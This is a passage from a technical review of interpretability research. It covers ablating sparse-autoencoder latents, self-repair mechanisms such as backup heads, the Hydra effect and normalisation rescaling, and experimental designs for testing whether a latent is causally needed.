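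It is less clear how many ablations with near-zero effect have this cause. Jack Lindsey found in 2024 that ablating a latent has a much larger effect than doubling its value, and that dampening it has almost as strong an effect as ablating it. If the output were flat around the latent's normal value, dampening should do much less than ablation. But a few latents with large effects can dominate such averages, so the output may still be flat around the normal values of weaker latents.

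The choice of measure can also make the curve look flatter than it is. In an appendix to *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani and colleagues changed the activation in equal steps just before the unembedding, where no later layer could correct for the change. The KL divergence still stayed low at first, then rose steeply. They therefore prefer to measure the distance between final-layer activations. By that measure, the part of the curve before the jump usually slopes gently. They left open whether there is a threshold below which changing a latent's value has no effect.

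Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, asked whether plateaus are narrower along meaningful directions. Theories of superposition predict this, because the network has to suppress interference between overlapping directions while still responding to real signals. The researchers rotated activations at layer 2 towards a chosen direction, keeping their length fixed, and measured how far they had to rotate them before activations near the end of the model changed markedly. They then repeated this with mixtures of two directions.

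They summarise the comparison in an exponent p. If two directions each break the plateau at length 1, a mixture with components a and b breaks it when

aᵖ + bᵖ = 1

With p = 2, only the overall length matters, and an equal mixture also breaks the plateau at length 1. With a larger p, the mixture has to be longer, up to 1.41 when p is infinite. So p > 2 means the model is more sensitive to the two pure directions than to mixtures of them.

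For the 33 most active latents of a GemmaScope dictionary for Gemma-2-9B, the average p was 2.28 and the median 2.19, compared with about 2.03 for random directions and principal components. The difference is consistent but small in practice. At p = 2.28, an equal mixture needs to be only about 4% longer than a pure direction to have the same effect. Latent directions seem slightly privileged, but they still have plateaus, so a small edit along one may have no visible effect. Plateaus therefore occur in at least one Gemma model, despite the earlier exception. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also point out that plateaus may have nothing to do with interference. The model may have learned to be robust, or later layers may move unusual activations back towards typical ones.

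Earlier work found that plateaus are more pronounced when more layers separate the edit from the measurement. If that holds for ablation, a near-zero effect on the output is weaker evidence of disuse for an early-layer latent than for a late-layer one.

### Tracking the input and driving the output

A near-zero effect can also mean that the researcher looked for the wrong change. The passages that activate a latent may not match the tokens its direction promotes, and neither guarantees that removing the latent will have the effect expected from its label.

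*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), by Arad and colleagues, separates two roles of a latent with two scores, both based on the tokens that the latent's direction promotes most. The *input score* measures how well those tokens match the text on which the latent fires, and the *output score* measures how well they match what the model writes when the researcher strengthens the latent. Latents with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the intended topic. The study covers only residual stream dictionaries for Gemma 2 models.

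It also measured steering, not ablation, so a high input score doesn't predict a zero ablation effect. A latent that tracks the input can be essential to a later computation whose result doesn't resemble the latent's label. The "starts with S" latent is a likely example. It responds to the word being read, and the first letter of that word rarely helps predict the next word of ordinary text. Ablating it might barely change the average loss on web pages, but the model could use it to answer a prompt that asks for the first letter. If a latent seems to track the input, a near-zero effect on its own token's logit is weak evidence that it is unused, and a task that needs the information is a fairer test.

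*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compares steering with latents chosen by statistical scores to steering with latents whose directions resemble that of a classifier for the target behavior. The two groups tended to steer about equally well, which suggests that several latents in one dictionary can push the model the same way. If they also fire on the same tokens, ablating one leaves the others to push the model that way. If they fire on different tokens, as the two latents for "L" do, each is needed where it fires, and ablating it has almost no effect elsewhere because it is inactive there. Counting how often the latents fire together would distinguish these cases.

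## How later layers compensate for a removal

A removed latent can also look unimportant because later layers change what they write and restore part of the lost effect. This is called *self-repair*. Researchers discovered it by ablating attention heads and whole layers, and most of what they know about its mechanisms comes from those components. Ablating a head or layer is usually a much larger edit than ablating a single latent.

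### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the total effect of an ablation minus its direct effect, both measured on the logit of the correct next token. In the earlier example, where the direct effect was −1.0 and the total effect was −0.3, the self-repair is 0.7. They hold the final layer normalisation at its baseline scale when calculating the direct effect, so a change in that scale counts as self-repair even if no later head or neuron changes its output.

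Redundancy can also make an ablation harmless, but the later components then behave as they did before. In each case below, the answer's logit is 1 before the ablation.

| What happens in the model | Direct effect | Total effect | Total minus direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy: two heads each keep a later neuron on, and the neuron writes the answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair: a head writes the answer, and a later head writes it only if it is missing | −1 | 0 | +1 |
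| Dependence: a later neuron writes the answer only if the removed head is active | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Redundancy and self-repair have the same total effect, so distinguishing them requires measuring the direct effect or observing the later components. Self-repair often relies on another kind of redundancy, because a later head can copy a name only if that name is still in the activations it reads.

The measure adds up all changes after the ablated component. A gap of zero could mean that later components did not react, or that some restored 0.4 while others lost 0.4. The measure is also of little use for components that mainly pass information to later layers, because such components have almost no direct effect to restore.

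### Backup heads

Researchers first observed self-repair in a task where GPT-2 small has to name the person who receives something. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the model's answer to 26 attention heads. Three of these, the *name movers*, copy the recipient's name to the output. On average, the logit for the correct name was 3.56 higher than the logit for the other name in the prompt.

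To check that they had found every head with this function, Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads at once. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that mention three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but deletes the information about who receives the object. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

They then measured the direct effects of the remaining heads in the damaged model and called the eight heads with the largest effects *backup name movers*. Before the removal, four of these heads already resembled name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied them, and the other two mostly copied the wrong name.

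*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the removal and found a slightly larger drop, from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects. That alone doesn't establish self-repair, because ablating merely redundant heads together would also do more damage than the sum of ablating each separately.

Gong and colleagues tested whether the suspected backup heads change their outputs when the name movers are removed. They removed the name movers and held a set of suspected backups at their outputs from the intact model. The preference for the correct name dropped sharply. If those heads had been doing the job all along, holding their outputs fixed should have made no difference, so the model had kept working because their outputs changed.

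They found these heads by ablating each remaining head twice, once with the name movers in place and once without them, and ranking the heads by how much their effect grew. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score that used only the intact model. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because Wang and colleagues chose the backups by how the heads behaved after the removal. The low score still makes sense, because a head that does nothing until the name movers are gone can look exactly like an irrelevant head in the intact model.

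The backups' growth was also a response to losing the name movers in particular, not to damage in general. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets at similar depths whose removal damaged the task and changed the output about as much. Removing the 16 best-matched sets instead of the name movers lowered the figure from 94% to 40%, slightly worse than chance.

### Heads that stop suppressing

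Wang and colleagues also found two heads that lower the correct name's logit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what one of them, head 7 of layer 10, does on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again because it has just appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

The head's weights support this description. For 85% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained, measured by KL divergence.

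On the naming task, the head responds to the name movers' prediction by lowering the correct name's logit, though not by enough to change the answer. Removing the name movers also removes most of what the head was suppressing. For example, the name movers might add 3.0 to the correct name's logit and the head might subtract 1.0 in response. If the name movers are removed and the head then subtracts nothing, the logit falls by 2.0 rather than 3.0, so the self-repair is 1.0 even though no other component has taken over the name movers' role.

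McDougall and colleagues measured how much this contributes in GPT-2 small by removing the three name mover heads and recording how each later head's direct effect changed. The two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which respond differently.

| Later head | When the name movers predict a name | After their removal |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing head | Attends to that name more and lowers its logit | Attends to it less and lowers its logit less |
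| Backup head | Attends to that name less | Attends to it more and raises its logit |

Both changes raise the correct name's logit, but they seem to depend on different signals. McDougall and colleagues took the name movers' changed outputs, deleted the part that directly promotes the correct name, and fed the remainder to the later heads. Most backup heads responded almost as before, so they must be reacting to something else that the name movers write.

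### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested whether a larger model also compensates. They gave a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla 1,209 prompts to complete with a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. At the last token, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with its output on 15 other prompts, and recorded the logit of the token that the intact model had ranked first.

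For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be larger, because the removal should also disrupt later layers that use the removed layer's output. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

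The late MLP layers compensated in another way. They lowered the answer's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues call this lowering *erasure* and use two toy models to show how it differs from true replacement. In both models, the output is x + f, where x is the component to remove.

| Toy model | Later component f | Output before removal | Output after removal |
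|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Always −x | 0 | 0 |
| Replacement | 0 while x is intact, and x's original value once x is gone | x | x |

Ablation changes neither output. The erased component never influenced the output, so an effect of zero describes its role correctly. In the replacement model, the component supplied the whole output before the removal, so an effect of zero understates its role.

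In Chinchilla, later layers compensated only partly for an ablated layer. McGrath and colleagues fitted a line relating each ablated layer's direct effect to the combined response of the layers after it. For the middle layers, the response restored about 70% of the lost logit. The line fit best at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance, and almost all of the response there came from MLP layers lowering the logit less than they normally do. After ablations in earlier layers, later attention layers accounted for more of the response.

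Wang and colleagues had guessed that backup heads come from *dropout*, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so favors models that still work without them. But Chinchilla repairs itself despite being trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair, though it may have strengthened the backups in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components and so favor robustness.

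### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ablated attention heads one at a time on general text, because factual prompts and sentences about gifts are narrow tests and removing a whole layer is a drastic edit. They used a million tokens for the Pythia and GPT-2 models and fewer for the others, and replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. A head only occasionally contributes strongly to the correct next token, so they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest.

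Many heads in the later layers of these models showed self-repair. The repair was incomplete, so ablating a head still usually lowered the logit a little. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token. In Pythia-410M, later components sometimes restored almost nothing and sometimes restored more than the head had contributed, so that removing the head improved the prediction. One head had large direct effects that showed no clear relationship to the change in the logit when it was ablated.

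Because of this variation, an average such as "70% repaired" can't be used to correct an individual ablation result. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation, and they identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

### Rescaling by the final normalisation

The final layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a scale proportional to its length. Removing a component usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows.

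Suppose the contributions to a token's logit add up to 20 and normalisation divides them by a scale of 10, which gives a logit of 2.0. One head supplies 4 of the 20. With the scale fixed, removing the head would lower the logit to 1.6, a drop of 0.40. But if the removal also lowers the scale to 9, the new logit is 16/9 = 1.78 and the drop is only 0.22. The smaller scale offsets 0.18 of the drop without any later head or neuron changing its output.

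If S is the scale before the ablation and S′ the scale after it, the change in the logit is

(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × direct effect

In the example, this is 0.111 × 2.0 + 1.111 × (−0.40) = −0.22. The repair comes from the first term, which amplifies what the other components had built up. The repair can exceed the loss: if the scale had fallen to 7.5, the logit would have risen to 2.13, and removing a helpful head would have looked beneficial. Rushing and Nanda observed such increases when they zero-ablated a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M.

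The rescaling applies to every token, so part of this repair disappears when the effect is measured as a logit difference. For example, if a competing token has contributions of 10, none of them from the removed head, its logit is rescaled too.

| | Before | After removal, scale fixed at 10 | After removal, scale of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct token's logit | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.78 |
| Competitor's logit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
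| Difference | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The normalisation restores 0.18 of the correct token's logit but only 0.07 of its lead over the competitor.

How often the scale falls depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the scale fell for 91% of tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. They capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 because the raw ratios were too extreme to average, and they treat the estimate as a rough indication. They sometimes describe it as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If normalisation and later layers each restore 30% of the direct effect, normalisation accounts for half of the self-repair.

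An experimenter can remove this rescaling by holding the scale at its baseline value. When Gong and colleagues did so, their method identified the backup heads in GPT-2 small more clearly, so rescaling can't be the reason those heads stand out.

### Neurons that stop erasing

McGrath and colleagues saw the other mechanism in late MLP layers. A neuron that lowered a logit in response to a head stops doing so once the head is removed, which offsets part of the drop in that logit. Rushing and Nanda call this *anti-erasure*.

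They found that a few neurons in the final MLP layer account for much of the repair at any one token. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, the neuron that repaired the most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. Many of the neurons that repaired the most had been lowering the correct token's logit before the ablation, as expected from the explanation.

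The neurons that compensate for a removal differ from text to text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten that repaired most on more than 16% of tokens. Around 40% of the neurons in the layer also changed slightly, and those changes largely cancelled. The contributions of the strongest neurons can therefore add up to more than the layer's total repair, so selecting those neurons after the fact exaggerates their share.

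### Counterweights

Suppression heads and erasure neurons both counteract a signal until the ablation removes it. Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general works this way. They say a later component responds to an earlier one at a fixed rate whether or not anyone intervenes, and an ablation only reveals the response.

Their evidence comes from the True/False task and the dose scale described earlier, on which +1 leaves a signal unchanged, 0 neutralises it and −1 replaces it with its opposite. In each of four models, they found one or two neurons that carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the answer. They set these neurons to a series of doses λ and measured how much each later direction supported the correct answer. Between −1 and +1, the support E was close to a straight line:

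E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the dose, and γ is the rate of response. Ahmad and colleagues call the later direction a *counterweight* if γ is negative and a *relay* if γ is positive, which means it passes the signal on.

Suppose a later neuron has an own part of 0.2 and γ = −1.0. In the intact model it contributes −0.8, which opposes the correct answer. Once the signal is neutralised, the neuron contributes +0.2. An experimenter who looks only at these two runs would think the neuron had changed its behaviour to compensate for the removal, but its contribution is the same linear function of the signal in both.

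Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues selected the directions because they promote or suppress words related to truth, so this ratio may not hold for other components. They fitted a line to each direction's responses at doses of +1, 0 and −1, and the lines predicted the responses at +½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of the direction's range. The error would have been much larger for a component that switched on suddenly at some dose.

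The size of γ could also be partly predicted from the weights. The more closely a later direction's input weights aligned with what the earlier neuron writes, the larger its response tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.73. This is weaker support than it seems, because the alignment correlated about as strongly with the direction's effect in the intact model.

Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 30% figure for heads. Replacing a head's output with zeros or with output from unrelated text usually shortens the residual stream, but swapping a signal for its opposite on a nearly identical prompt may not.

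Ahmad and colleagues also tested the account on GPT-2 small's naming task. Of the ten heads that the intervention could affect, seven followed the line, and all seven were labeled counterweights. But the label requires only a negative slope. A backup head that contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.6 after a removal also has a negative slope, even though it never opposed anything. The result shows that most of these heads respond in a graded way, but not that each one had been working against the answer.

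### Corrections between neighbouring layers

Components also oppose each other when nothing is ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the directions of what each layer adds to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to write partly against the layer just before it. The cosine similarity between neighbours averaged about −0.2. Layers further apart wrote in unrelated or slightly similar directions.

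The models learn to compensate during training. In published checkpoints of OLMo 7B, compensation was absent after 5% of training, had begun to appear by 21%, and grew stronger afterwards.

To test whether a layer reacts to the layer before it, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's contribution to the next layer's input from zero to twice its normal size. The next layer's opposition grew and shrank almost in proportion. When they removed the contribution completely, the next layer often wrote slightly *in favour* of the missing direction, most clearly in early layers. This matches the graph of a counterweight, which opposes a signal at its normal strength and mildly supports it once it is gone.

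A linear approximation of the next layer showed that it tends to fully cancel some of the strongest directions in the previous layer's output and to reinforce others by about half. If a component writes 1.0 along a cancelled direction, the next layer writes −1.0, so ablating the component changes nothing beyond that layer. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that one layer produces several interpretations of a token and the next, which has gathered more context, removes the wrong ones.

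Corrections between neighbours can't explain all self-repair. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, yet Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads in it. The pattern is also strongest in the first two-thirds of a model's layers, while most of the measured repair of direct effects follows ablations in later layers. The pattern does support the more general idea behind counterweights, because it shows that models routinely contain opposition of varying strength that an ablation would release.

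### Iterative inference as an alternative

Rushing and Nanda discuss a different explanation, the *iterative inference hypothesis*. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the prediction, and each layer updates it to reduce the remaining error. If someone removes a head that would have reduced part of that error, the error is still there when a later head reads the stream, so the later head reduces it instead.

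Some of their evidence fits this hypothesis well. The backup heads in GPT-2 small also copy names on ordinary text without any ablation, so they do more than replace ablated heads. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the same residual stream that the name movers read, the backups began copying the name. But the hypothesis doesn't cover heads that attend to the previous token or continue repeated sequences. These seemed not to be repaired at all, perhaps because no later head can easily perform the same function.

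Other evidence fits both explanations. When the output of a head in GPT-2 Medium is added to its own input, the head writes less towards the correct token, in proportion to the amount added. The head could be detecting that the correct token has already been promoted, or it could have a fixed negative response to a direction that it happens to write itself.

An ordinary ablation can't show how a later component compensates for a removal. In every row of the next table, a head contributes 1.0 to the answer's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.4 because a later component restores the other 0.6. The refining component adds 60% of whatever is missing from a target of 1.5.

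| Later component | Contribution with the head intact | With the head at half strength | With the head removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight that opposes the head | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Backup that switches on below half strength | 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Refinement towards a target | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.9 |

The half-strength column distinguishes a switch from opposition and refinement. The straight lines that Ahmad and colleagues found are evidence against switches, at least for the directions and heads they tested. The contribution in the intact model distinguishes opposition from refinement. On the naming task this evidence is mixed, because the two suppressing heads opposed the correct name before the removal, but the backup heads had no large negative effect. Released opposition therefore explains a sizeable part of the repair on that task, but probably not most of it.

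A third experiment would remove the head and supply the answer another way, for example by adding the correct token's direction to the residual stream. A component that refines the draft should then stop compensating, because the draft is already right, whereas one with a fixed response to something else the head writes should continue. McDougall and colleagues found that the backup heads hardly depended on the part of the name movers' output that promotes the name, which suggests a fixed response. This doesn't rule out iterative inference, since a head could write a separate signal that the task is complete. Identifying that signal, and showing that adding it alone turns the backups off, would be the clearest evidence for Rushing and Nanda's version.

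## What an ablation shows about whether a latent is needed

Researchers ablate a latent to learn whether the model needs it, but they seldom explain how the measured effect supports their conclusion. The argument has three premises.

1. The edit removes the latent's information and nothing else.
2. The rest of the model works as it did before.
3. The chosen measure registers what the latent does.

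If these hold, a large effect is supposed to mean that the model needs the latent, and a small effect that it doesn't. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this reasoning to the philosopher David Lewis. On Lewis's account, an event depends on a cause if it would occur with the cause but not without it.

A zero effect shows that, on the tested text and by the chosen measure, the output would have been the same without the latent's contribution. The latent may still have helped produce the output.

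### When the edit removes too much or too little

Ablation subtracts the vector zd, which later layers may use for more than one purpose. Suppose a latent for legal text has the direction (0.8, 0.6), and a latent for French has the direction (0, 1). A later neuron promotes French words, and its output is the amount by which the second coordinate exceeds 3.5, or zero if it doesn't. On an English contract, the legal latent has the value 5 and contributes 3 to that coordinate, so the neuron outputs zero. On a French contract, the legal latent again contributes 3 and the French latent adds 4, so the coordinate is 7 and the neuron outputs 3.5.

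Ablating the legal latent on the French contract lowers the coordinate to 4 and the neuron's output to 0.5. The effect is large, but the model doesn't use the fact that a text is legal to decide that it is French. The neuron responds to the French direction, which overlaps with the legal direction, so removing the legal latent also changes the neuron's output. The measured effect is real, but this *crosstalk* makes it a false positive for the claim that the model needs the legal latent's information.

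One can test for crosstalk by splitting the edit and removing only the part of zd that lies along the French direction. If this reproduces the whole effect, the rest of the latent's contribution didn't matter. Chanin and colleagues split an edit similarly to check why the latent for "short" affected spelling.

The ablation can also remove too little. If the error term or another latent carries a copy of the information, the model still has it afterward.

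### When the rest of the model changes

Self-repair makes a latent look less important than it is. Setting a latent to zero can also make it look more important than it is, if zero is an ordinary value for the latent but unusual given the rest of the activation.

Suppose two latents, z₁ and z₂, always have equal values, and a later neuron outputs max(0, z₂ − z₁), so the neuron outputs 0 on all real text. If both latents have the value 3 and an experimenter ablates z₁, the neuron outputs 3 and shifts the logits. The model does depend on the two latents staying equal, but the effect comes from a neuron that is normally inactive. Ablating both latents keeps the neuron's output at 0, so a joint ablation can expose a false positive as well as a false negative.

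### When the measure misses the latent's role

Mueller points out that a latent can control a later latent, and the later latent can control the output, without the first latent affecting the output. He uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks, and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. In a language model, a latent might likewise set off one mechanism that raises a logit and another that lowers it.

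A latent can help the model build an intermediate result while hardly affecting the output being measured. Marks and colleagues found a circuit in Pythia-70M that continues numbered lists. It contained a latent in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit explained what activated that latent. Mueller reran their method, measuring effects on that latent's value instead of on a difference between logits, and found latents in layer 0 for particular numbers, in layer 1 for sequences of numbers, and in layer 2 for increasing sequences.

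This is an anecdote about one latent, and Mueller labelled the others by hand. The search also found latents for numbered citations, which may reflect the texts in the sample more than a general mechanism. Still, the example shows that a latent can look dispensable for the output while helping to drive another latent that the output does depend on.

### Two sufficient causes

The argument can fail even when all three premises hold. In Mueller's example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so the bottle still shatters if one is taken away. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. The argument needs a fourth premise, that nothing else in the model already has the same effect.

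In *preemption*, Suzy's rock hits first and Billy's would have hit a moment later. Mueller counts backup heads and the Hydra effect as examples, and says that a simple ablation will find the main component but not its backup. That is true only if the backup compensates partially, because with full compensation, ablating the main component would have no total effect and the measurement would miss both.

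Mueller also wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components support the same output, their contributions usually add up, so ablating any one of them has a visible effect. But Mueller argues against dismissing a few missed causes as a minor problem, because some kinds of behavior may be encoded more redundantly than others, and single ablations would then systematically miss the causes of those behaviors.

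### Self-repair after removing one latent

There is little evidence that later layers repair the loss of a single latent. No published study seems to have measured this by comparing direct and total effects for individual latents. Cho and colleagues report high "recovery" figures for single-token latents, but these describe the ablated layer itself.

The closest evidence comes from single neurons. Editing a neuron, like editing a latent, changes one number that scales a fixed direction. Ahmad and colleagues found that later components responded to such edits roughly in proportion to the size of the edit. But they edited the one or two neurons that accounted for more than half of the effect on the answer, and few latents account for nearly that much.

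Whether repair is proportional to the size of the edit matters because ablating a latent usually makes a much smaller edit than ablating a head. Suppose later layers restore 0.6 when an ablation removes 1.0 from a logit. The table shows three ways they might respond when an ablation removes only 0.1.

| How later layers respond | Left after a loss of 1.0 | Left after a loss of 0.1 | Share of the small loss that remains |
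|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the loss | −0.4 | −0.04 | 40% |
| Only to losses above 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 100% |
| By absorbing any loss up to 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 | 0% |

The model could therefore repair the same share of a small edit's effect as of a large one's, none of it, or all of it. A component that switches on only after a large loss would produce the second row, and a flat region around the activation would produce the third. The results of Ahmad and colleagues favour the first row, and adding a curved term to their straight-line fits changed the slopes by less than the margin of error. However, their smallest edit still moved the neuron a quarter of the way to its value on the opposite statement, so it is unknown whether the line continues down to the size of a typical latent's edit.

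When an ablation removes a smaller component, the rescaling by the final normalisation probably shrinks faster than the component does. Suppose the residual stream has length 10, and an ablated head supplies a component of length 4 at right angles to the rest. Removing it leaves a length of √84, about 9.17, so the normalisation scales up every remaining contribution by 9%. Removing a latent's component of length 1, also at right angles to the rest, leaves √99, about 9.95, so the remaining contributions grow by only 0.5%. The latent's component is a quarter as long as the head's, but the amplification is about an eighteenth as large. The difference can be smaller if the latent's direction isn't at right angles to the rest of the stream.

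Ahmad and colleagues also found that, in models where two neurons carried the signal, editing both changed more of the later components than editing either one alone. For small edits, the response to editing both exceeded the sum of the separate responses. If latents behave the same way, removing one of several latents that share a signal would cause less compensation than removing them together.

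Even if other components restore only part of an ablated latent's effect, the remainder can be too small to detect. Heimersheim and Nanda are not very worried about backup behavior in larger components, because if a component adds X to a logit and its backup restores 0.7X, the remaining 0.3X is still a relatively large effect. That leaves 0.9 for a head that adds 3.0, but only 0.006 for a latent that adds 0.02, and a researcher surveying many latents could easily classify that one as nearly inert.

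### Holding later components fixed

The most direct way to exclude repair is to measure the direct effect alone. With the final normalisation held at its baseline scale S, removing the latent changes the logit of token t by

−z (d · uₜ) / S

where uₜ is the token's column of the unembedding matrix. This tells the experimenter what the latent itself writes to the output, and it requires no second forward pass. It leaves out everything the latent does through later layers, which for a latent in an early layer may be nearly everything. Ahmad and colleagues add that such direct readings become less accurate with distance from the output, and they suggest this is why researchers have found compensating components only in late layers.

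A gap between the direct and total effects shows that later layers responded, but not whether they recovered the missing information. McGrath and colleagues note that a later layer might restore only the logit, or might also replace what the ablated layer would have supplied to other layers. They say that distinguishing the two would require ablating several components.

In *path patching*, the experimenter lets the edit reach one chosen later component and holds the other routes at their baseline values, or does the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that this distinguishes cases that ordinary patching does not. In each row below, ablating latent A lowers a logit by 2.0, and B is a later component that responds to A.

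| What happens in the model | Effect with B free | Effect with B frozen |
|---|---|---|
| A affects the output only through B | −2.0 | 0 |
| A writes 1.2 itself, and B adds 0.8 in response | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| A writes 3.0 itself, and B cancels 1.0 of it | −2.0 | −3.0 |

Only the third row involves repair. When A disappears, B stops cancelling, and the logit falls by less than A had contributed.

*Circuit Tracing*, which produced Anthropic's 2025 attribution graphs, uses constrained patching to prevent the MLPs in a range of layers from compensating for the ablation and masking its effect. This makes it suitable for testing whether the latent's contributions do what the graph predicts. Layers after the range can still compensate, but repeating the test with the range extended to later layers would show how much the added MLPs offset or amplify the effect.

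All of these designs ablate the latent while freezing some components, which still behave as if it were present. They measure what the latent contributes in the intact model, but they can't show what the model would do without it, because the frozen components can't respond to the ablation.

### Removing and restoring two latents

Testing for overdetermination requires ablating the suspected substitute latent too. Suppose a model must predict "are" or "is" after "These old keys". At the last token, latent D fires on the plural determiner "These" and latent N fires on the plural noun. A later neuron adds 3 to the logit of "are" if either latent fires, and the logit of "is" stays at 0.

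With both latents in place, "are" leads by 3 and the loss, counting only these two words, is 0.05. Removing either D or N alone changes nothing. Removing both lowers the lead to 0 and raises the loss to 0.69. The two single effects add up to zero, even though the latents together produce the entire preference for "are".

In the reverse experiment, *restoration*, the experimenter runs the model on a corrupted prompt such as "This old key", on which the neuron is inactive, and sets one latent to its value from the original prompt. The table compares four ways the two latents could produce the same lead of 3.

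| Arrangement | Remove D | Remove N | Remove both | Restore D alone | Restore N alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either latent is enough | 0 | 0 | −3 | +3 | +3 |
| The neuron needs both | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Each contributes half | −1.5 | −1.5 | −3 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| N fires only if D is missing | 0 | 0 | −3 | +3 | 0 |

If the neuron needs both latents, the single effects add up to −6, twice the effect of ablating both together. The single effects sum to the joint effect only when the latents contribute independently. Heimersheim and Nanda call the arrangement where either latent is enough an OR gate, and the one where both are needed an AND gate. Ablating one latent at a time identifies both members of an AND gate and neither member of an OR gate, while restoring one at a time does the opposite.

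Joint ablation can miss the effect in the last row. N is 0 in the baseline run, so subtracting its baseline contribution along with D's removes nothing extra, and the effect stays at 0. The joint effect of −3 appears only if the experimenter ablates D, checks whether N has started to fire, and holds N at zero. Ablating a latent doesn't change other latents in the same dictionary unless the experimenter encodes the activation again, so substitutes like N would usually be in a later layer.

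Joint ablation shows whether the model needs at least one member of the set. It doesn't show which members matter, and researchers have to guess which latents to include. With 100 active latents on a token there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Mueller accepts that testing every combination is infeasible and suggests a greedy search, which adds one component at a time, as a compromise. In the OR case, both effects are zero at the first step, so the search can't tell which component to add first unless it uses restoration.

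Restoration tests whether a latent's value is sufficient to recover the behavior, given whatever the corrupted prompt leaves intact. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that restoration can make earlier components look unnecessary. In their toy example, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and promotes "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its saved value already reflects the head's output. Restoring the head alone does not, because "Peace" is still missing. The same caution applies to the experiments in which researchers restored a few late latents after removing the error terms.

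Mueller extends restoration to texts without a corrupted partner. He recommends injecting a high value into a component when it is inactive, and counting the component as a cause if ablating it weakens the behavior or the injection produces the behavior. This finds more causes, but an injected value may not fit its context, which brings back the risk of false positives.

### Matched controls

The designs so far mostly guard against missing a latent that matters. A control measures how much damage a similar edit does, which guards against calling a latent needed when it isn't. For a single latent, a good control edits the same token positions by a vector of the same length, for example along the direction of another latent that is active there. If both edits raise the loss equally, the damage isn't specific to the latent under study.

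Hoang and colleagues used matched random sets in this way for their joint ablations. But a control can't reveal redundancy, because ablating a latent that has a perfect substitute will do no more damage than ablating its control, however much the model uses that latent.

### Whether the important latents recur and are specific

"The model needs this latent" also doesn't specify on which inputs or for what. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures both on six tasks: two-digit addition, evaluating true/false expressions, naming the recipient, a multiple-choice question about the colors of objects, and two sets of school science questions. Its main experiments cover five models, and an appendix repeats them with dictionary latents in Gemma-2-2B.

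The researchers inserted a GemmaScope dictionary after each of the model's 26 layers, for a total of about 426,000 latents, and fixed the error terms at their values from the intact prompt.

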